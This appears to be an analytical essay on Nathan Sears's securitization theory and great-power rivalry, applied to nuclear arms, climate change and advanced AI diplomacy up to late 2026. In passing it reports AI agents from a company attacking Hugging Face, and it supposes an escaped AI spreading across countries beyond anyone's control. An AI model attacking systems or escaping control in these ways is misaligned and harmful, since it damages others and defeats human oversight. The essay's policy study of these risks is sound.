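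Vladimir Putin has been unusually open about his intentions. According to Carnegie Endowment (2020), he said in a 2018 television interview that he would order a nuclear response if Russia's warning systems detected a nuclear missile attack. He accepted that this would be a catastrophe for humanity, but asked, "what do we need a world for if there is no Russia in it?" He was describing retaliation, which every nuclear power threatens in some form, and he had an interest in sounding determined. Still, his answer implies that Russia's survival is worth more than everyone else's, which is what Sears feared national security would lead to. Because he would be relying on warning systems that could be wrong, his intent would be dangerous even if nobody had attacked.

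Each government has part of the means to wreck the climate, though none intends to. Its control over those means is only partial, because households, farms and companies produce the emissions. China's government owns many of the country's power stations and can order them to close more easily than an American president can close a private one. It therefore has more control over its country's emissions than the US government has, and arguably more responsibility for them.

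A state can easily possess AI without having hostile intent or being able to control it. A state could also cause a catastrophe by using AI deliberately, for example to develop a biological weapon or to try to disarm a nuclear rival. It would then have both the means and hostile intent, and its rivals could try to deter it, as they do with nuclear weapons.

A state could also cause a catastrophe by racing carelessly and building a system that nobody could stop. Its leaders would have lost control while trying to gain power or just to keep up. Threatening such a government with retaliation could give it another reason to hurry. Agreed limits that each side could check would suit this case better.

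Finally, a state could fail to restrain a firm. The government might not possess the system or even know it existed. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, a private company, attacked Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the American government ordered or wanted the attack. If the damage had been catastrophic, people abroad would have blamed the company first, but they would also have asked why the government had allowed it to run the test.

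International law has dealt with cases in which private activity in one state causes harm in another. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941, on the principle that a state may not allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another country. The tribunal awarded compensation and ordered controls on the smelter.

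The same principle could make a government responsible for an AI company on its territory, though the precedent fits only partly. Scientists could trace the fumes to Trail, measure the damage and calculate its cost. An escaped AI system might spread through computers in dozens of countries before anyone identified its source, and compensation would be worthless if civilisation had collapsed. The ruling's order to control the smelter in future is more useful for AI, because a government can impose controls before a disaster.

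A government's responsibility also weakens once a model can be downloaded. The United States could order OpenAI to shut down a system that ran only in OpenAI's data centres. If a Chinese company released a similar model openly, the Chinese government could punish the company but could not retrieve the copies. It could have prevented the harm before the release, but it could no longer stop it, and the person causing it might be anywhere.

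### Whether "great power" names the right actor

Belfield notes that Sears's question has led other researchers to study where the means of destruction are, who owns them, and whose interests they serve. Their work suggests looking beyond states. A firm with a sufficiently dangerous AI system would count as a great power if the standard is the capacity to endanger humanity, even without an army, territory or a seat at the United Nations.

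Calling AI companies great powers would stretch the term too far. A government can cut off a company's electricity, arrest its managers or seize its computers, provided it acts before losing control of the AI system. No higher authority could do the same to a great power in the ordinary sense. Companies can still be sources of an existential threat.

The term is awkward for states as well. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* discusses an argument by the political scientist David Baldwin that power in one area may be useless in another. For example, an army cannot persuade a foreign central bank to change its exchange rate. The capacity to destroy humanity is even harder to use, because a state that carried out the threat would also destroy itself. A state with this capacity can still struggle to win a trade dispute or a conventional war.

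Sears's definition could also encourage governments that want status to acquire the means to end civilisation, because it ranks states first for having them. Sears wanted the label to bring special responsibility, but leaders may find the rank more appealing. SIPRI (2026) finds that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power, after decades of efforts to reduce their role.

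More specific terms than "great power" would identify more clearly who could cause a catastrophe. The relevant actors are nuclear-armed states for nuclear war and large emitters for climate change. For AI, they are the leading developers and the governments with authority over them. France has nuclear weapons even if nobody calls it a great power, and India is a larger emitter than Russia. Knowing that China is a great power does not help establish whether a particular Chinese company tests its models properly.

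The term "great power" is more useful for discussing "great power management", which Sears mentions in his abstract. This is the idea that the strongest states share a duty to keep order among states. A treaty to limit nuclear arsenals could achieve little without the United States and Russia, and increasingly China. An agreement on advanced AI would mean little without the United States and China, although Russia's absence would matter much less. Action on climate change would also require the United States and China, along with India and the European Union, neither of which is on Sears's list of great powers.

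## Whether treating AI as a security emergency would help

An agreement to limit advanced AI would require the United States and China to give up something that each hopes will make it stronger. Governments rarely do that in ordinary politics, but in an emergency they accept sacrifices that they would otherwise refuse, which is the main argument for treating AI as a security emergency. But leaders can also use an emergency to justify the opposite policy. A president who thinks the nation's survival depends on AI may waive planning rules to build data centres faster, keep safety research secret and refuse to negotiate with rivals. Which policy leaders choose depends largely on whether they are trying to protect the nation or humankind.

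### Emergencies above the level of the state

Buzan and Wæver developed the idea of macrosecuritization in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) to fill a gap in their own theory. They had concentrated on what they call the middle level of world politics, where states and other organised groups deal with each other. Securitization is easiest there because such groups readily see each other as threats and their leaders have an audience. A prime minister can address the nation on television and ask parliament for money, but nobody holds a comparable office for humankind as a whole.

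Buzan and Wæver suspected that they had underestimated how much happened above the middle level. A macrosecuritization concerns something larger than a state and draws many smaller security issues together. In the Cold War, the classic case, Western governments presented communism as a threat to a whole way of life, and local wars in Korea and Vietnam became parts of one struggle. The idea of a planetary climate threat can have a similar effect. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, show how it shapes people's view of Greenland's ice, which they see both as a danger to distant coasts and as endangered itself.

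A macrosecuritization doesn't have to protect everyone, as the Cold War shows. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence, also writes of a duty to "the free world". That group is larger than one nation, but it still has an enemy, China. Persuading leaders to think on a larger scale could therefore still lead to an arms race.

### Sears's explanation of failure

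Sears defended his doctoral thesis, "Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure", at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). It is about attempts to protect humanity as a whole. He defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on a subject presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action that could remove the danger, but states then do too little.

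Sears's explanation, given in the thesis abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, starts from the fact that no world authority can declare an emergency for humanity and act on it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears thought that two narratives compete for their leaders' attention. "Humanity securitization" treats the danger itself as the enemy, which gives rivals a reason to restrain themselves jointly, while "national securitization" treats another state as the enemy, so each state needs to be stronger. When the national narrative prevails, leaders fear "the Other" more than the existential threat.

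Sears named three conditions that affect which narrative wins: how stable the distribution of power is, what domestic groups want and how much influence they have over the state, and what political leaders believe about threats. All three were unfavourable when governments discussed international control of atomic energy in 1946. Only the United States had the bomb, and Soviet scientists were trying to build one. Many American atomic scientists wanted an international authority, but officials who distrusted Moscow had more influence in Washington. Truman and Stalin each suspected the other of seeking an advantage.

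The conditions are harder to apply to AI. China's rise has made the distribution of power less stable, which fits his theory. But the most influential domestic group, the heads of AI companies, has promoted both narratives. Several have warned of human extinction and also argued that America must stay ahead of China.

Sears's definition makes his theory difficult to test. Anyone who classifies a past attempt as a failure already knows that states did too little, and may then look for a national narrative to explain it. A fairer test would classify leaders' speeches before looking at what the leaders did. Rivalry could also cause both the narrative and the failure. If two governments distrust each other because one is overtaking the other, they will talk about national survival and refuse limits on their weapons. A campaign to change how they talk might then achieve little.

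*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* explains such failures with less emphasis on rivalry. It examines the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. People who try to securitize a threat to all of humanity end up challenging the system of sovereign states. Policy makers working inside that system tend instead to "eternalize" the threat, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

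This fits climate change better than Sears's theory does, because a government that delays closing its coal-fired power stations is usually more worried about electricity bills than about a foreign enemy. It could also happen with AI if accidents became frequent but stayed small, because officials might come to accept them as a normal part of using the technology.

### Disputed successes

Great powers have sometimes agreed that a danger to humanity requires extraordinary action. According to Belfield's *Nathan Sears*, the thesis counts nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as successes of this kind, and international control of atomic energy, climate change, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI and biodiversity loss as failures.

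Nuclear winter is a surprising case to count as a success, since it is not obvious what extraordinary action it led to. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him, and the superpowers agreed to large cuts in their arsenals from 1987. But they also had other reasons, including the cost of the arms race and their improving relations.

Belfield questions whether efforts to control biological weapons succeeded, because the Soviet Union violated the 1972 convention. The great powers had formally reached a consensus, but the convention included no inspections that might have revealed whether they were sincere.

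The Soviet cheating fits poorly with Sears's list but may support his theory. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, Soviet fear of the United States outlasted the agreement. An AI treaty without inspections would be open to the same suspicion, and a training run may be easier to hide than a factory making tonnes of anthrax.

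Belfield also thinks Sears missed a success, the international control of anti-ballistic missiles, which he suggests is "an excellent example of great power consensus and cooperation". The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the superpowers' defences against each other's missiles. This example is harder to reconcile with Sears's theory because the two governments were still rivals and still cared mainly about their own security.

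### Who would speak for humanity

Sears assumed that more success in treating dangers to humanity as emergencies would be good, but Hobson and Corry are not sure. They see his framework as itself an attempt at securitization, because saying that "humanity" needs protection helps to create a single humanity on whose behalf somebody must act. They fear that this could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and point out that liberal governments have already justified wars and interventions as ways of protecting human life.

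Talking about "humanity" can also obscure large inequalities in the case of AI. Bolivia has done almost nothing to bring about a loss of control over AI, but it would share the consequences with the United States and China. If the leading states agreed to freeze AI at its present level, Bolivians would be safer, but the leaders would keep their advantage over them. An American president could describe restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as a way to protect humankind, and the Chinese government could not tell this from an attempt to keep China weak.

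The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the best evidence for Sears's first success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, and more than 60 years later only nine do. But the treaty places most of its demands on countries without nuclear weapons, which promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. On disarmament, the five nuclear powers it recognises promised only to negotiate in good faith. These powers had less trouble agreeing on extraordinary measures when most of the burden fell on others.

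Hobson and Corry's other main objection, that security measures against risks have no natural limit, applies readily to AI. The authorities might begin by licensing only the largest training runs. As developers learned to build equally capable systems with fewer chips, the authorities would have to lower the licensing threshold to keep restricting them. Each reduction would seem reasonable to people who had accepted the one before, but the authorities would then be monitoring universities and small companies, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers.

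Hobson and Corry also doubt Sears's claim that the logic of security stays the same when it moves from the state to the planet. Wæver based securitization theory on how national security worked in the 20th century, with a sovereign government, an outside enemy and exceptional powers. Officials who applied it to humanity might bring all three with them. Hobson and Corry ask whether national security is really obsolete for dangers of this size, or whether we "only wish it to be so".

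### Common security and last resort

A defender of Sears could reply that even without the language of humanity, governments would still declare emergencies on behalf of nations, and that these can also serve a small elite and outlast their purpose. A better question is what kind of emergency would be least open to abuse. Lewis-Jones and Floyd each provide part of a reply to Hobson and Corry, though neither was responding to them.

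Lewis-Jones recommends common security, an idea from a 1982 report by an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Under common security, rivals accept each other's right to survive and look for arrangements that make both safer, rather than each pursuing national security against the other. This partly addresses the fear that one powerful state would speak for everyone, since its main rival would have to agree. It does less for countries outside the agreement, because the United States and China might make each other safer while still ignoring a country such as Bolivia.

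Lewis-Jones also tries to explain why nuclear powers have not already chosen common security. He thinks they depend on nuclear weapons for ontological security, a stable sense of who they are. NATO, for instance, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. A familiar enemy can be reassuring even when it is dangerous. Lewis-Jones concludes that survival cannot be the nuclear powers' real motive, because deterrence could destroy them.

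A leader may know that deterrence is dangerous and still believe that disarmament would be more so. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but both kept their nuclear weapons. The two leaders may have seen these weapons as part of their national identity, or each may have feared that the other would cheat. Inspections can reduce the fear of cheating but do little about attachment based on identity. Lewis-Jones writes only about nuclear weapons, but leaders who came to see their country as the natural leader in AI might be just as reluctant to accept limits on it.

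In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones argues that the securitization of humanity must find a way to overwhelm the securitization of nuclear deterrence. His 2025 article adds that it can succeed only if states see humanity's survival as part of their own national security. Belfield ends his tribute with a similar claim, that existential security is national security. Sears, by contrast, treated the national and human narratives as competitors.

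Floyd's theory of just securitization limits when anyone may treat a danger as an emergency. The threat must be real, those who act must have the right intention, and the good they do must be in proportion to the harm. Emergency measures must also seem more likely to work than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics and deciding to do nothing.

In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd sets a stricter test for when emergency measures become a duty. Governments must first try workable, less harmful options at least once and see them fail, because watching an option fail is better evidence than predicting that it will. Until then, governments keep some freedom to choose how they respond. Trying ordinary measures may also shrink the problem, which helps a government that faces ten emergencies but has the money and staff for five. Floyd allows an exception when the evidence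 is already clear. For example, a country with ballistic missiles flying towards it does not have to try diplomacy before shooting them down.

The danger of losing control of AI is hard to fit into this scheme. A government can go to war if economic sanctions fail, but it could not fix a weak AI safety rule after an irreversible failure. It also lacks evidence as clear as a missile in flight. However, small failures may provide enough warning. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a leading company's own precautions could fail. It did not show that binding national rules would fail, because the United States had no comprehensive law of that kind.

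On Floyd's reasoning, governments should first put ordinary rules into effect and do not yet have a duty to declare an emergency. They might still be permitted to declare one if they had good evidence that ordinary rules would be less effective. The protection of the ozone layer, which Sears also studied, gives some reason to try ordinary rules. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The protocol was an environmental treaty with trade restrictions, and it helped that companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals. AI has no such substitute, so cooperation would probably be harder.

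Floyd bases her test on the available evidence rather than on what a leader believes, but a government that wanted emergency powers would still be judging the evidence in its own case. Common security would help, because the government would also have to persuade a rival with its own experts and reasons to be sceptical.

### The diplomatic record

Governments have already tried to deal with nuclear war, climate change and AI through international diplomacy, with very different results:

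| Case | Threat to humanity named? | Exceptional measures? | Strongest states bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes, in the preamble | Yes, both superpowers gave up nationwide missile defence | Yes, until 2002 |
| UN Security Council on climate change, since 2007 | By some speakers, but not by the Council | No | No |
| AI summits, since 2023 | At first, as "catastrophic" harm | No | No |
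| US–China AI dialogue and White House accord, September 2026 | Only indirectly | No | No |

The ABM Treaty came closest to what Sears wanted. The American and Soviet governments wrote in its preamble that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for all mankind". They promised not to defend their countries against missiles, except for two limited areas each, later reduced to one. Leaving nearly all its citizens undefended is an extraordinary thing for a government to do in the name of security. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

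Both governments were still thinking about national security. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and each side expected the other to respond to them by building more missiles. Both could therefore serve their own interests and reduce a danger to everyone by accepting the same limit on defences. Lewis-Jones considers this overlap between national and shared interests necessary, and it counts against the idea that thinking in national terms must override concern for humanity.

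The overlap did not last. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and did not admit the violation until 1989. Either side could also leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. National security had made the treaty possible, but it was also why President George W. Bush used this right to withdraw the United States thirty years later, in 2002. He wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

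Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council in 2007. The Council can make decisions that all UN members must obey, so this might have been a step towards exceptional measures. Pacific governments called climate change their "single greatest threat" in a 2018 declaration. David Attenborough, the British broadcaster, told the Council in 2021 that it presented "threats to security of a new and unprecedented kind".

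*PLAN E*, a paper published by the US Marine Corps University, cites both statements but suggests that people caught up in climate disasters often describe their experience in the language of threats without wanting anyone to securitize the problem. Calling something a threat is therefore weak evidence that someone is asking for emergency powers.

The Council itself has been much more cautious. In 2011 it agreed only that climate change might, in the long run, make existing threats to peace worse. Ten years later, Ireland and Niger proposed that the UN consider climate-related security risks when trying to prevent conflicts. Twelve of the fifteen members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed it. Even this proposal would not have required any country to burn less coal. China, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution, so the Council cannot impose emissions cuts on any of the three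 states that Sears called great powers.

*A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, a student essay published by E-International Relations, argues that securitization is partly why progress on climate change has been slow. It argues that securitization encouraged governments to protect their national interests, and it recommends desecuritization, or returning the subject to ordinary public debate. The evidence for this is weak. Governments were slow to cut emissions before the UN Security Council discussed climate change, and the Council never took emergency action that could have displaced ordinary politics. Governments negotiated the Paris Agreement in the UN's regular climate talks. The language of security seems to have made little difference either way.

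AI diplomacy began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. These measures were sensible but ordinary, and no government accepted a limit on what it or its companies could build.

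Sixteen companies made a more specific promise in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, each company would set its own thresholds, and no government could enforce the promise. That September, the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty does not require governments to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, which leaves out much of what worried Sears.

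The summits' organisers gradually emphasised danger less. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", the Paris meeting in February 2025 was an "AI Action Summit", and the New Delhi meeting a year later was an "AI Impact Summit". In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. Vance's talk of winning is close to what Sears meant by national securitization.

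Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the UN Security Council about AI on 23 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, 2026). The United States and China can veto Council resolutions on AI, as they can on climate change, so the Council could not bind either country without its consent.

Two days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange is due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

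The incident channel is the nearest thing in AI diplomacy to common security, because it gives two rivals a way to discuss accidents that could harm both. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, nine years before they limited missile defences. But the new channel does not limit either country's AI, and it will be useful only if governments are willing to admit problems to a rival and their companies report those problems to them in time.

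On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. An American aircraft maker faces much stricter rules when it wants to sell a new airliner. The accord concerns companies, so it does not limit what the US government may do with AI.

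In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The appointment is compatible with either of Sears's narratives, because an intelligence chief could help the United States stay ahead of China or help check whether China was keeping an agreement.
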